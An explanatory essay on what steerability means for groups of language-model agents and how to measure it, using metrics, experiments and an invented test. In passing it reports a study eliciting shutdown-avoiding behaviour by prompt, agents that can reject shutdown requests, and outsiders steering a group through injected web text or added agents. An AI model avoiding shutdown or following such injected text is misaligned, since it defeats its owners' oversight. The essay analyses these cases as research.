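# Steerable multi-agent systems: what steerability means for groups of language-model agents and how it is measured

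## What is a group of language-model agents, and what does it mean to steer one?

A multi-agent system is a group of software agents whose outputs affect one another. Here, each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some groups are teams with assigned roles, in which one agent plans, others look things up, and another checks what they found. Others are populations of equals, in which each agent sees what the rest have done and responds to it. Steering a group means changing something about it (a prompt, a message, the list of members) so that the group as a whole reaches an outcome the steerer has chosen. That outcome is the target, and whatever the steerer changes is the steering input. For a single model, *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) defines steerability as the capacity to adhere to a broad range of user-specified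 goals. For a group, the target concerns what several agents produce together, but the steerer may have access to only one of them.

In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. These figures include agents that work alone. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* reports that the data company Databricks saw multi-agent workflows on its platform grow by 327 percent. DQ Channels' *Databricks State of AI Agents report signals enterprise shift* adds that this growth took place over four months and that the data cover more than 20,000 customers. This is weak evidence of how common such groups are, because it is a vendor's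 growth rate with no starting level and is drawn mostly from 2025. It is more telling that the most popular agent type on the platform was a supervisor, an agent that directs and monitors other agents.

### Agents, messages and handoffs

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role or a goal and lets it act over several steps, often with tools and some memory of what it has done. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes an agent as a language model that autonomously uses tools in a loop. In each pass, the model reads its goal and the history so far and writes a request, such as a search query. Ordinary software then runs the query and adds the result to the history. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* sorts tools into three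 types: data tools, which read a customer database or search the web; action tools, which send an email or update a record; and orchestration tools, which are other agents.

An agent that can call another agent is already part of a group. Since these models work on text, one agent influences another by adding to the text the other reads. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of its programming tool, describes a simple way to do this. Each agent has a mailbox file on disk, and other agents send it messages by writing to that file. A shared list shows which tasks are pending, in progress or completed, and an agent that finishes one task can claim the next. The software reports a message as sent once the write to the file succeeds. This confirms delivery, but someone steering the group is concerned with whether the recipient then changes what it is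 doing.

Agents also pass work to one another, which is called a handoff. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses the word only when a specialist agent takes control and becomes responsible for the reply to the user. It excludes cases where a manager agent calls a specialist as a tool and stays responsible for the reply. Researchers use the word more loosely for any point where one agent's output goes to the next. This looser sense suits the study of steering better, because at each of these points someone can read the work, comment on it or send it back before it affects later work.

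### Teams, peers and agents with different owners

In many teams one agent, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. In Anthropic's research feature, for example, a lead agent plans, creates subagents that search in parallel, and collects what they return. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

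A smaller team, the five-role search team that Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) built in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, will serve as a running example. Suppose the question is which of two films has the older director. A planner breaks the question into subgoals and sends them to two searchers, who could take one film each and look for evidence at the same time. A verifier checks their findings against the question. A summariser then writes the answer from the evidence and the verifier's verdict. The planner divides the task, as the orchestrator does, but the work then follows a fixed route from role to role.

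A peer population has no planner or lead. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) examined whether such populations can agree on one of several equally good options. In the simulations, some models always reached agreement and others never did. For a given model, agreement stopped emerging beyond a critical group size.

The other running example is a population of this kind. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated fifty agents that all run on the same model. Each one supports option A or option B, where the options might be cats and dogs, or two opposed views on immigration. At every step the software picks one agent at random, shows it a shuffled list of the choices of the other 49, and asks which option it wants to support. The agent has no memory of earlier rounds and does not see its own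 previous choice. The names on the list are random characters that change at every step, so no agent can build a reputation. The state of the whole population then comes down to a single number,

$$m = \frac{N_A - N_B}{N},$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ count the supporters of each option and $N$ is 50. An even split gives $m = 0$, unanimity for A gives $m = 1$, and forty supporters of A against ten of B give $m = 0.6$.

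In both examples, a single experimenter controls every agent. Most groups outside the laboratory are also run by one actor, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 call for research proposals issued with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the British research agency ARIA. But the foundation also sees the beginnings of ecosystems in which agents with different owners meet on shared digital infrastructure. There, an owner can rewrite only its own agent's instructions. It has to influence the other agents through what its agent tells or offers them, or through the rules of the platform.

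These types overlap. A Claude Code team has a lead that assigns tasks, but its members also message one another directly and claim work themselves, so a steerer who instructs only the lead does not control every message the members receive.

### Where someone can steer

A person can steer a group by changing the individual agents, the connections between them, the messages they exchange, the group's membership, or the agents' rewards.

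Steering usually starts with the individual agent's instructions. Anthropic describes prompts as its main way of influencing its research system. Early lead agents created as many as fifty subagents for simple questions, so the engineers wrote into the prompt that simple fact-finding should use one agent and three to ten tool calls, and that only complex research should use more than ten subagents. They also warn that small changes to the lead agent can unpredictably alter the subagents' behaviour. This is a side effect, a change in something the steerer did not ask to change. A steerer with access to the model's internals can also add a vector to its activations, the numbers it computes while generating text. This method, called activation steering, is unavailable to customers who can only send text to a company's model.

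Roles and links can change while every individual prompt stays the same. *TacoMAS* (2026), the template for Shen and colleagues' five roles, treats a group as a graph whose nodes are agents with their roles and whose edges show who communicates with whom. While the group works, a fast process updates each agent's capabilities, and a slower one edits the edges and adds or removes agents. In the search team, a steerer could send the searchers' evidence straight to the summariser without waiting for the verifier's verdict. Among the fifty peers, every agent sees every other, but a steerer could show each agent only some of the others.

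A steerer can intervene during a run through the messages agents send each other. Shen and colleagues added a supervising agent to the search team that reads each pending handoff and can pass it on unchanged, attach a note for the recipients, or return the work to the sender with a reason and a request to retry. The peers exchange only their choices, but a steerer can use those too. Each agent responds to the majority it sees, so a minority that produces more than its share of content can look larger than it is, as De Marzo and colleagues point out.

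De Marzo and colleagues directly tested whether changing a group's membership can steer it. They added committed agents, which back option B whatever the others do, to the fifty ordinary agents and later removed them. On a question about gender self-identification (A) against biological sex classification (B), 35 committed agents moved the population to B, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable (A) against non-renewable energy (B), the group returned to renewable energy after the committed agents left, even when there had been 225 of them, more than four times the population they had joined. Changing the membership can thus steer a group very effectively or hardly at all depending on the question, which is a reason to distrust any claim that a group is steerable in general.

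Neither example includes payoffs. The prompt for the fifty peers mentions no incentives, and the members of the search team earn nothing for a good answer. Payments and penalties matter more when the agents have different owners. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) compares an AI agent to the utility-maximising agent of economic theory, except that a designer can program or train the AI agent's utility. A developer may be able to build in the concern for a deadline that an employer would pay a worker to have. Experiments are needed to test whether agents respond to payoffs as the theory predicts.

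### Skill, alignment and stopping

A group can be good at its task and still be hard to direct, as the search team shows. Shen and colleagues describe runs in which the searchers have already delivered an answer that satisfies the question, but the verifier keeps rejecting it because it gives too much weight to its own job of admitting only answers beyond doubt. They class this as goal drift, a gradual departure from the overall goal. The team has the skill to find the answer, but in such a run no one has a way to get the verifier to accept it.

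Adding a supervisor to a team of agents does not guarantee useful steering. Shen and colleagues tested a team on seven sets of questions, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with a reference answer. Without steering, the team averaged 42.49. When an untrained supervisor intervened at every handoff, the average fell by 7.14 points and the number of actions per question rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The team lost roughly 10 to 20 points on the four sets where its unsteered scores were highest, but improved on two of the other three. Some of this pattern may mean little, because high scores have further to fall. Shen and colleagues then trained the supervisor and left the team's models unchanged. With the trained supervisor, the team averaged 5.34 points above its unsteered score and took 11.9 actions per question.

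So the team's skill stayed constant while the effect of steering went from harmful to helpful, and a statement about steerability has to include who is steering and with what. One limitation of the experiment is that the target was always the correct answer, which is also what the skill score measures. A cleaner test would be to ask the team halfway through for something else, such as an answer to a narrower question, and see whether all five roles follow. The models were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might make a better supervisor without special training.

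Anthropic's research system was also more capable than it was steerable, though for a more mundane reason. In 2025 it outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on the company's internal test, but its lead agent could not steer the subagents while they worked because it had to wait for each batch to finish. This limit came from how the software scheduled the agents, so more capable subagents would not have removed it. In the newer Claude Code teams, a user can message any member while it works and redirect it, although the feature is experimental and off by default.

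Alignment is about whether the members are disposed to do what people want, while steerability is about whether someone can move the group. In the gender question above, the fifty peers always settled on A when they started evenly split, so the model leaned towards A. When 45 of them started with B and five with A, nearly every run ended at B. ("Misaligned" in this experiment means contrary to the model's own leaning, whether or not the answer is right.) Well-disposed members therefore don't guarantee where the group ends up. A highly steerable group isn't necessarily safe either, since it will also follow someone with bad intentions. Using the 35 committed agents to move the group would be useful to its owner, but would count as an attack if anyone else did it.

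Stopping a group requires no target. Someone who halts the search team in its third round of revisions avoids a fourth but gets no answer. According to the Claude Code manual, a user types a message to redirect a member, presses one key to interrupt its current turn, and presses another to stop it. The lead can only send a shutdown request, which the member may reject with an explanation, so stopping an agent can depend on its cooperation when the order comes from another agent. In the peer population, ending the intervention is easy but has little effect. After the committed agents leave, the other fifty keep supporting B because each still sees a majority for B, so an owner who wanted A back would have to steer the group again.

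## When does a group count as steerable?

Steerability comes in degrees, and researchers have mostly worked out how to measure it for single models. There are two main definitions. One measures how much a model's behaviour changes when someone tries to steer it, and the other measures how close the behaviour comes to what the user asked for. A model can do well by one and badly by the other. Both definitions apply to groups, with some changes.

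### How far behaviour moves

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt steerability as the degree to which prompts can shift a model's evaluation profile from its unsteered baseline. To build a profile, an experimenter gives the model a set of prompts, scores the answers on several traits, and records how often each combination of scores occurs (their joint distribution).

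Their benchmark uses statements that a person with a given character might make. To steer a model towards conscientiousness, the experimenter lists $k$ such statements as principles in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before the user's message. The model then answers yes or no when asked whether it would say various other statements about the same trait. The number $k$ is the steering budget. The statements can push a trait up, the positive direction, or down, the negative one. For either direction, the steerability index is

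$$\gamma_k = \frac{W(q_0, q_{\text{goal}}) - W(q_k, q_{\text{goal}})}{W(q_{\text{goal}}, q_{\text{opp}})}.$$

Here $q_0$ is the unsteered distribution of scores on the trait, and $q_k$ is the distribution after $k$ statements. The model would produce $q_{\text{goal}}$ if every answer went in the requested direction and $q_{\text{opp}}$ if every answer went the opposite way. $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least shifting it takes to turn one distribution into another. The numerator is how much closer the prompt moved the model to the requested extreme, and the denominator is the distance between the two extremes. An index of 0.3 means the prompt moved the model 30 percent of that distance, and a negative index means the model moved the wrong way.

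A single statement moved Llama-3-8B by an average of 0.22 of the range in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative. More advanced models generally moved further and levelled off after fewer statements.

A low index, though, can mean either that a model resists steering or that it had little room to move, as Miehling and colleagues recognise. If a model already scores 0.9 on a trait, a prompt that raises the score to 1 produces an index of only 0.1, because the index divides the change by the full range rather than by the remaining 0.1, which they call the steering capacity. Interpreting a low index therefore requires the baseline score.

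The same thing happens with the fifty peers and their question about gender. The score here is $m$, the balance of opinion. Unsteered, the group ends near $m = 1$, which is option A. With 35 committed agents, the group ends near $m = -1$. The group's index is therefore about 1 towards B and about 0 towards A, even though A is the easiest outcome to get.

### How close it lands

Although Miehling and colleagues define the profile as a joint distribution, each statement in their dataset is labelled for only one trait. The benchmark therefore measures one trait at a time, and can't show whether a prompt for thoroughness also makes the model colder. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) designed the definition in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* to detect such side effects. They asked models to rewrite texts and treated each text as a point in a goal-space, whose axes are measurable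 attributes scaled from 0 to 1. They used reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length.

The original text sits at $z_0$, the user's target at $z^*$ and the model's rewrite at $\hat z$. Steering error is the straight-line distance $\|z^* - \hat z\|_2$. Chang and colleagues average it over starting points and targets spread evenly across the space, so that a rare request (more formal but shorter) counts as much as a common one. They then split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part across it. Writing $e = z^* - \hat z$ for the error and $u$ for the direction from $z_0$ to $z^*$, with length 1, the two scores are

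$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\|z^* - z_0\|_2}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\|e - (e \cdot u)\,u\|_2}{\|\hat z - z_0\|_2}.$$

Suppose a text starts at (0.2, 0.5), where the first number is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The user wants it much harder to read but equally formal, so the target is (0.8, 0.5). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7). The error is (0.2, −0.2), with a length of about 0.28, because difficulty fell 0.2 short of the target and formality rose by 0.2 when it should have stayed the same. Miscalibration is the 0.2 shortfall divided by the requested change of 0.6, or about 0.33. Orthogonality is the 0.2 change in formality divided by the distance the text actually moved. It moved by (0.4, 0.2), a distance of about 0.45, so orthogonality is also about 0.45. Because the denominators differ, 0.33 and 0.45 don't combine to give the error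 length of 0.28.

When Chang and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B for harder text with no change in formality, it tended to raise the formality as well. Across four attributes, its median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking attribute levels at random. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but side effects stayed large. Newer models may well do better, but it is still useful to measure miscalibration and side effects separately, because an overall error score would not have shown which of the two was improving.

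A low side-effect score doesn't by itself show that a group is steerable. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter model copied the source text unchanged for 13.2 percent of prompts, and a copy has no side effects. When the researchers trained the model only to avoid side effects, its average miscalibration rose from 0.986 to 1.463. Likewise, a group that ignores its steerer will appear to have no side effects.

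The two definitions give conflicting results for a system that swings to an extreme at the slightest push, as the fifty peers often do. Miehling's index is high for such a system, but so is Chang's error whenever the user wanted something in between. Chang's miscalibration score is undefined when the steerer wants the group to stay where it is despite pressure to drift, because the formula divides by the requested movement, which is zero. Plain steering error still works in that case.

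### What changes with a group

A group's outcome can't be inferred from its members' individual behavior. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) compared how often a single agent picks each of two words with how often a population of 24 such agents settles on each. For the pair "her" and "his", populations built on Qwen and Phi models settled on "her" and those built on GPT and Llama settled on "his", although the individual tendencies were nearly identical. Testing the members individually would have given the wrong baseline for at least some of these groups. According to the version published in August 2026, interaction can magnify individual biases, overturn them or create new ones, and the effect doesn't grow steadily with group size. A steerability score measured on 24 agents may therefore be wrong for a group of 200.

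Averages are also more misleading for groups. The average $m$ for the fifty peers would be 0 if every run ended in a 25–25 split, but also if half the runs ended with everyone supporting A and half with everyone supporting B. De Marzo and colleagues found that for some starts between an even split and a 45-to-5 majority for B, the distribution of outcomes had more than one peak. A steerer who wants a balanced group needs to tell these cases apart, so the definition has to refer to the distribution of outcomes over repeated runs, as Miehling's does.

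A steerer can often influence only part of a group and see only part of what the group does. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* classifies the changes a person can make to a group's plan as semantic or structural, global or targeted, and high-level or low-level. In Shen and colleagues' formal model, the steerer reads an observation at each decision point, which may leave out much of the system's state. For example, a steerer who sees only handoffs can't stop a search agent from wasting several queries before its first handoff.

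Each input can also affect agents that never received it. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), a planner watches a series of agents make decisions and chooses how precise the next agent's private information will be, for example about a car. The planner doesn't tell anyone what to choose. Agents also learn from one another's actions, so a well-informed early choice can influence many later ones. Other agents can also undo an input's effect. A steerer might persuade one of the fifty peers to switch, but that agent might switch back after seeing the other 49 on the opposite side.

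### Reaching a target once and reaching many reliably

Control engineers defined controllability for groups of agents long before agents ran on language models. In *Graph-Theoretic Characterizations of Structural Controllability for Multi-Agent System with Switching Topology* (2012), a group is controllable if someone can drive the whole group to any desired configuration through the agents' local interactions and perhaps a few commands to some leaders. *Target Controllability of Multiagent Systems under Directed Weighted Topology* (2023) studies a weaker condition that covers only a chosen subset of agents, and shows that each agent in that subset must be reachable from the leaders through the network.

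These definitions suit agents that follow known equations. No such equation exists for a language model's response to a message, and the response may differ from run to run. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) found that when a language model changes the agents' roles or the links between them, researchers almost never certify that agreement within the group survives the change. There seems to be no standard definition of steerability for groups of language-model agents.

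The closest formal account comes from work on single models. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) considers only a model's inputs and outputs. An outcome is reachable from a given start if some sequence of permitted inputs leads to it. The model is controllable on a set of outcomes if all of them can be reached from every start within the same number of steps. Because that definition is too strict to test, the paper relaxes it by accepting outcomes within a small margin, ignoring very rare ones, and requiring success from most starts instead of all. In the paper's example, a conversation can open in four ways and the user asks for a sentence of one to ten words. If lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 are each reachable from three of the four openings, those lengths are controllable from 75 percent of starts.

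Models can fail this test even on simple targets. Cheng and colleagues asked three small models for stories at a requested level of formality and gave feedback for up to five turns. None was fully controllable without examples in the prompt. Five examples made Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B fully controllable, but not SmolLM3-3B. Larger models did better, but a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without examples still missed the requested formality by an average of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the 0.33 expected from random output.

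People have trouble getting a model to produce even outputs it is known to be capable of, so proving that a suitable prompt exists doesn't show that anyone can find it. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) showed users an image that a model had generated and asked them to reproduce it by prompting the same model. Other people rated the attempts unsatisfactory 60 percent of the time. A user's fifth attempt was closer to the image than the first in only 62 percent of cases, where 50 percent would mean no progress.

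Vafa and colleagues use this to separate two kinds of shortfall. If $r$ scores how well an output $x$ serves the user, $X$ contains all possible outputs, $S$ contains those the model can produce, and $h$ is what the user actually obtains, then

$$\max_{x \in X} r(x) - r(h) = \underbrace{\max_{x \in X} r(x) - \max_{x \in S} r(x)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{\max_{x \in S} r(x) - r(h)}_{\text{steerability gap}}.$$

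The search team has a steerability gap because its verifier keeps rejecting a correct answer, and more skilled searchers would not close that gap. Vafa and colleagues also point out that a model with only one possible output has no steerability gap, because every user gets the best output the model can produce. By that measure, fifty agents that always support A would be perfectly steerable, so a definition of steerability needs to include a range of targets.

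### A working definition for groups

The following definition combines ideas from work on single models with elements specific to groups. No single paper states it in this form.

A group is steerable over a set of targets if, for each target and each starting condition considered, a steerer with permitted inputs and a limited budget can bring the group's outcome within a tolerated error of the target by a set time, and keep it there for a set period, with at least a set probability. In symbols, the steerer must have a strategy within the budget such that

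$$\Pr\left[\,\|\hat z_s - z^*\|_2 \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for all } s \text{ from } t \text{ to } t+h\,\right] \ge p$$

for every target $z^*$ in the set $T$ and every starting condition in the set $X_0$. Here $\hat z_s$ is the group's outcome at time $s$, $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error, $t$ is the deadline, $h$ is the holding period and $p$ is the required probability. The strategy can depend on the target and on whatever the steerer is able to observe. The outcome includes attributes that should stay unchanged, so side effects count towards the error.

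For the two running examples, a steerer might fill in the parts like this. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Part | Search team | Fifty peers |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | An answer to the original question; an answer to a narrower question asked halfway through | Everyone for A; everyone for B; an even split |
| Permitted inputs | Notes on handoffs and returned work | Temporary committed agents |
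| Budget | Two interventions per question | 35 added agents |
| Time | Before the summariser writes the answer | While the committed agents are present and for a set period after they leave |
| Tolerated error | A correct answer with at most two extra actions | $m$ within 0.1 of the target |
| Probability | Nine runs in ten | Nine runs in ten |

On the gender question, the fifty peers probably meet this standard for A and B. They move to A without steering, and 35 committed agents moved them to B permanently. An even split looks much harder, because a group that starts evenly split moves to A. So the peers may count as steerable if the targets are only A and B, but not if an even split is added. On the energy question, they fail for B as well, because they went back to renewable energy after the committed agents left. Without a holding period, the same experiment might have counted as a success.

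Requiring several targets also guards against mistaking the group's natural behaviour for the effect of steering. If two targets are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, no outcome can be within $\varepsilon$ of both, so a group that behaves the same way whatever the steerer wants can't reach both targets more than half the time each. If $p$ is above one half and the group reaches each target with at least that probability from the same start, the steerer's inputs must have affected its behaviour. With a single target, showing this requires a comparison with the unsteered group.

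The budget can matter just as much to whether a group counts as steerable. When Shen and colleagues used their trained supervisor on a single agent, it raised the average score by 6.66 points with fewer than one intervention per question, and by 17.11 points at the highest intervention frequency. A plot of how the set of reachable targets grows with the budget is often more informative than either figure alone. Miehling and colleagues similarly plot their index against the number of statements.

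Anyone applying the definition has to choose, among other things, which attributes to measure and which starting conditions to consider. Cheng and colleagues warn that their guarantees don't transfer if the inputs, the outcome measure or the range of starting conditions change. A verdict on whether a group is steerable likewise depends on these choices, so two researchers could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same group.

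### Who is allowed to steer

The definition so far doesn't specify who does the steering. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, distinguishes authorised steerability, the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, the ability of attackers to elicit behaviour the builders disallow. Safety requires high authorised steerability, so that instructions to stop or refuse work, while security requires low unauthorised steerability.

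Hoscilowicz tested single models on 76 scenarios about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would adopt similar means, such as avoiding shutdown. One short addition to the prompt encouraged such behaviour and another forbade it. For Qwen3-30B Instruct, a judge model found the behaviour in 81.69 percent of answers with the encouraging text and 2.82 percent with the forbidding text. The difference is far too large for wording or a noisy judge to explain. But the experiment had no unsteered baseline, so we can't tell how much either addition changed the model's normal behaviour. Because both additions were made through the prompt, the experiment shows that the model follows whoever writes the prompt, but doesn't measure authorised and unauthorised steerability separately.

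A researcher could measure them separately in a group by applying the working definition twice, once with the inputs available to the owner and once with those available to an outsider. The owner of the search team can rewrite every role, while an outsider may only be able to put text on a web page that a searcher reads. But that searcher passes on its findings, so the text may influence a verifier and a summariser that never saw the page. A group also offers some protection that a single model doesn't. A rule about who may join, which requires no change to the underlying model, would keep an outsider from adding 35 committed agents, although it wouldn't help against someone who had taken over existing members.

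Permission to steer doesn't guarantee that the steering benefits the group. In *Steering the Herd*, planners could greatly improve their own results by exploiting how agents learn from one another. Whether the agents as a whole gained or lost depended on how well the planner's objectives matched theirs. A platform operator may be entitled to choose what information agents receive and still use that power against the interests of the agents' owners.

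### When people disagree about the target

People may want different things from the same system, and steerability is one proposed way to deal with that. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), as summarised in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026), sets out three approaches. In Overton pluralism, a model presents a range of reasonable answers. In distributional pluralism, it reproduces the spread of opinion in a population. In steerable pluralism, it lets users and institutions guide it towards the values they choose.

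Steerable pluralism only works if the model can adopt a wide range of positions. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* describes how training pulls models towards a generic, educated and accommodating assistant, and notes that this tendency often persists when a user asks for something else. If all the agents in a group run on one such model, they could each have a different role and still tend towards similar positions.

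Ratto and colleagues object more fundamentally that current methods treat steerability "primarily as a control problem", in which someone supplies the values and the system follows them. This approach is too limited when the values are incomplete or in conflict, or when people still have to negotiate them. Their example is a patient with worsening chronic pain whose specialist appointment is six weeks away and who can't afford more time off work. Asking the patient to choose a value setting in advance would miss most of the problem.

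One proposed system has a clinical agent that considers the patient's safety, an advocate that considers money and access to care, and an institutional agent that considers the fair use of scarce appointments. Each agent gives a recommendation with reasons and has to respond to the others' claims. An explicit rule then determines the result. For instance, clinical risk might take priority when there are signs of harm, and the patient's circumstances would then influence the choice among the acceptable options. The system keeps a record of the exchange so that people can challenge the result.

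A defender of the control view can reply that, in this design, someone still steers the group by deciding which roles take part, what evidence they may use and which rule ends the discussion. Ratto and colleagues partly agree, since they call the selection of roles a governance decision. The working definition also allows targets for the procedure, such as requiring every agent to answer the others' objections before the group makes a recommendation. To count as steerable, a deliberating group would still have to follow such a requirement reliably, and its owner would have to be able to correct the group.

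I find this reply convincing about the mechanics, but it doesn't settle whether the steering is legitimate. Steering error is measured against a target, and when the people affected haven't agreed on one, a low error shows only that the group obeyed whoever set it. Deliberation may help them find a target, but it is uncertain whether agents can do the deliberating, since Ratto and colleagues offer a design and leave the testing to future work. The fifty peers give some reason for caution because they follow majorities, although they exchange choices but not reasons. A useful test would give the clinical view to three agents instead of one while keeping the arguments the same. If the recommendation changed, that would show the group was swayed by how many agents held the view.

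## How is the steerability of a group measured?

To measure how well someone can steer a group, an experimenter compares the group's behaviour with and without a steering input. Most of the work goes into ruling out other explanations for the difference. Researchers have no standard procedure for this, so the steps below combine ordinary experimental practice with advice from *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). The guide, from Australia's Gradient Institute, is for organisations that control all the agents they run.

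The following test and its figures are invented to illustrate the steps. Ten agents maintain a shared program for forty rounds, and each agent makes one change per round. The steerer wants the agents to describe their changes in a log that people can read later. A run meets the target if at least eight of the ten agents add a log entry in the round the experimenter checks. The experimenter makes 50 steered runs, in which a supervisor posts a reminder before each of the first twenty rounds, and 50 runs without reminders.

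### The target and the baselines

The experimenter first writes down the target, the outcome measure, the round to check and the number of runs. This rules out choosing whichever criterion looks best afterwards, such as seven agents in round 18 instead of eight in round 20. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) had to identify when agents first encountered a malicious instruction. Before looking at the outcomes, they required their method to succeed at least 70 percent of the time for each type of source. It succeeded 69.31 percent of the time for one type, so they reported that the measurement had failed.

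A steerable group must reach a range of targets, so the experimenter should also set a second target, for example that no more than two agents write in the log.

The next step is to compare the steered runs with unsteered ones. In the invented test, 20 of the 50 groups (40 percent) keep a good log without any reminder, so the reminders account for only part of the 70 percent success rate. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give a real example from ActBench, a collection of tests of agent safety. Responses from outside services carried 84.9 percent of the successful attacks, but they also carried the attack in 84.6 percent of the tasks that Pakhomov and Nijkamp could classify. The first figure therefore mostly reflects how the collection was built, rather than any special vulnerability of agents to such responses.

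Another set of runs should use placebo messages, which match the reminders in length and timing but don't mention the log. Without them, the experimenter can't tell whether the reminders work because of their content or because any interruption makes the agents more careful.

The single-agent comparison gives one agent all the work and the same reminders. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing groups with single agents to find out whether coordination improves performance. In a steering test, the comparison also helps distinguish the model's response to the reminder from the effect of working in a group. If a lone agent kept the log in 95 percent of runs and the group in 70 percent, something about the group would be making the instruction less effective, perhaps because each agent assumes that another will write the entry.

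### Strength, side effects and cost

The steering gain is the steered success rate minus the unsteered rate, here 70 − 40 = 30 percentage points. It applies to one input at one strength. To see how the effect depends on strength, the experimenter repeats the test with weaker and stronger versions of the input and plots the results as a dose-response curve. Suppose success is 46 percent with reminders before every fifth round, 60 percent with reminders before every other round, and 70 percent with reminders before every round. A steady rise like this is hard to explain as a fluke in one set of runs, and the steerer can use the curve to see what success rate to expect from less frequent reminders.

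The curve needn't rise steadily. A population of peers may ignore a few committed agents, then adopt their position when one more joins them. Too much steering can also do harm, as when the untrained supervisor lowered the search team's score by intervening at every handoff. An experimenter who tried only one strength of steering could miss the threshold in the first case or the useful range in the second.

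The experimenter also records what else changed. The ten agents might keep a perfect log by making only trivial changes that are easy to describe, so the experimenter counts finished features and new errors. The experimenter also tracks how much text the agents process and how many steps they take, because reminders add text and may add steps. If the steered group uses twice as many steps, some of the unsteered runs should get the same number, because otherwise the extra work might explain the gain.

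### Taking the input away

After round 20 the reminders stop, and the experimenter keeps watching both sets of runs.

| Runs that meet the target (invented) | Unsteered | Steered until round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 20 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Round 30 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 29 of 50 (58%) |
| Round 40 | 20 of 50 (40%) | 26 of 50 (52%) |

Averaged over the two later checks, 55 percent of the previously steered runs meet the target. The retained effect is the part of the gain that is left:

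$$\text{retained effect} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{unsteered}}}{p_{\text{steered}} - p_{\text{unsteered}}} = \frac{55 - 40}{70 - 40} = 0.5.$$

The average does not show the decline from 0.6 at round 30 to 0.4 at round 40, so researchers should report when they measured a retained effect. The unsteered runs also have to continue. If they had also risen to 55 percent by then, the groups would have been learning to keep a log on their own, and the reminders would have had no lasting effect.

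It isn't obvious what withdrawing an input means for agents that work in text, because the supervisor's old reminders may remain in each agent's conversation history after the supervisor stops posting. That history can strongly affect how agents behave. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on repeated social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate. Replacing rounds in an 80-round history with made-up cooperative ones raised cooperation in one model from 6.9 to 97.4 percent.

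An effect can also persist in the agents' surroundings. In ChainSWE, a test that Pakhomov and Nijkamp also cite, programming agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when each one started from a correct version of the program, but only 36.5 percent when they had to build on earlier work. In the invented test, agents that had forgotten every reminder might still copy the entries they saw in the log. To find out what sustains the effect, the experimenter could erase the agents' memories in some runs and the log in others. The fifty peers had no memory, so only each other's current choices could have kept them on B. (Physicists call this kind of dependence on the past hysteresis.)

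### Repeating the test

A result from one group may depend on its size, the model it runs on or the task, so the last step is to repeat the test with each of these changed. Reid and colleagues suggest also trying several wordings of the instructions with the same meaning, since in their view someone who rewords a prompt or adds a tool is effectively testing a different agent. If "record your changes" works much worse than "write each change in the log", the experimenter has learned mostly about the effect of wording, not about the group.

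Repeating runs is less useful for finding rare failures. A failure that happens in one run in a hundred has about a 60 percent chance of never appearing in 50 runs. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend looking for such failures deliberately, for example by breaking a communication channel or adding a malfunctioning agent, instead of running the normal version many more times.

### The run is the unit of evidence

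With 50 runs on each side, chance alone could account for part of the 30-point gain. The usual approximate 95 percent interval for a difference between two proportions is

$$0.30 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \times 0.6}{50} + \frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}},$$

or from about 11 to 49 points. The reminders very probably help, but the test can't say whether they help a little or a lot. They also don't make the group steerable if the required success rate is nine runs in ten. The interval for the steered success rate itself runs from about 57 to 83 percent, all of it below 90.

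The retained effect is even less certain. If the two later checks of each run mostly agree, the interval around the remaining 15 points is about −4 to 34. This includes zero, so the reported "one half" is compatible with no lasting effect. The experimenter would need about 170 runs on each side for an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 15 points.

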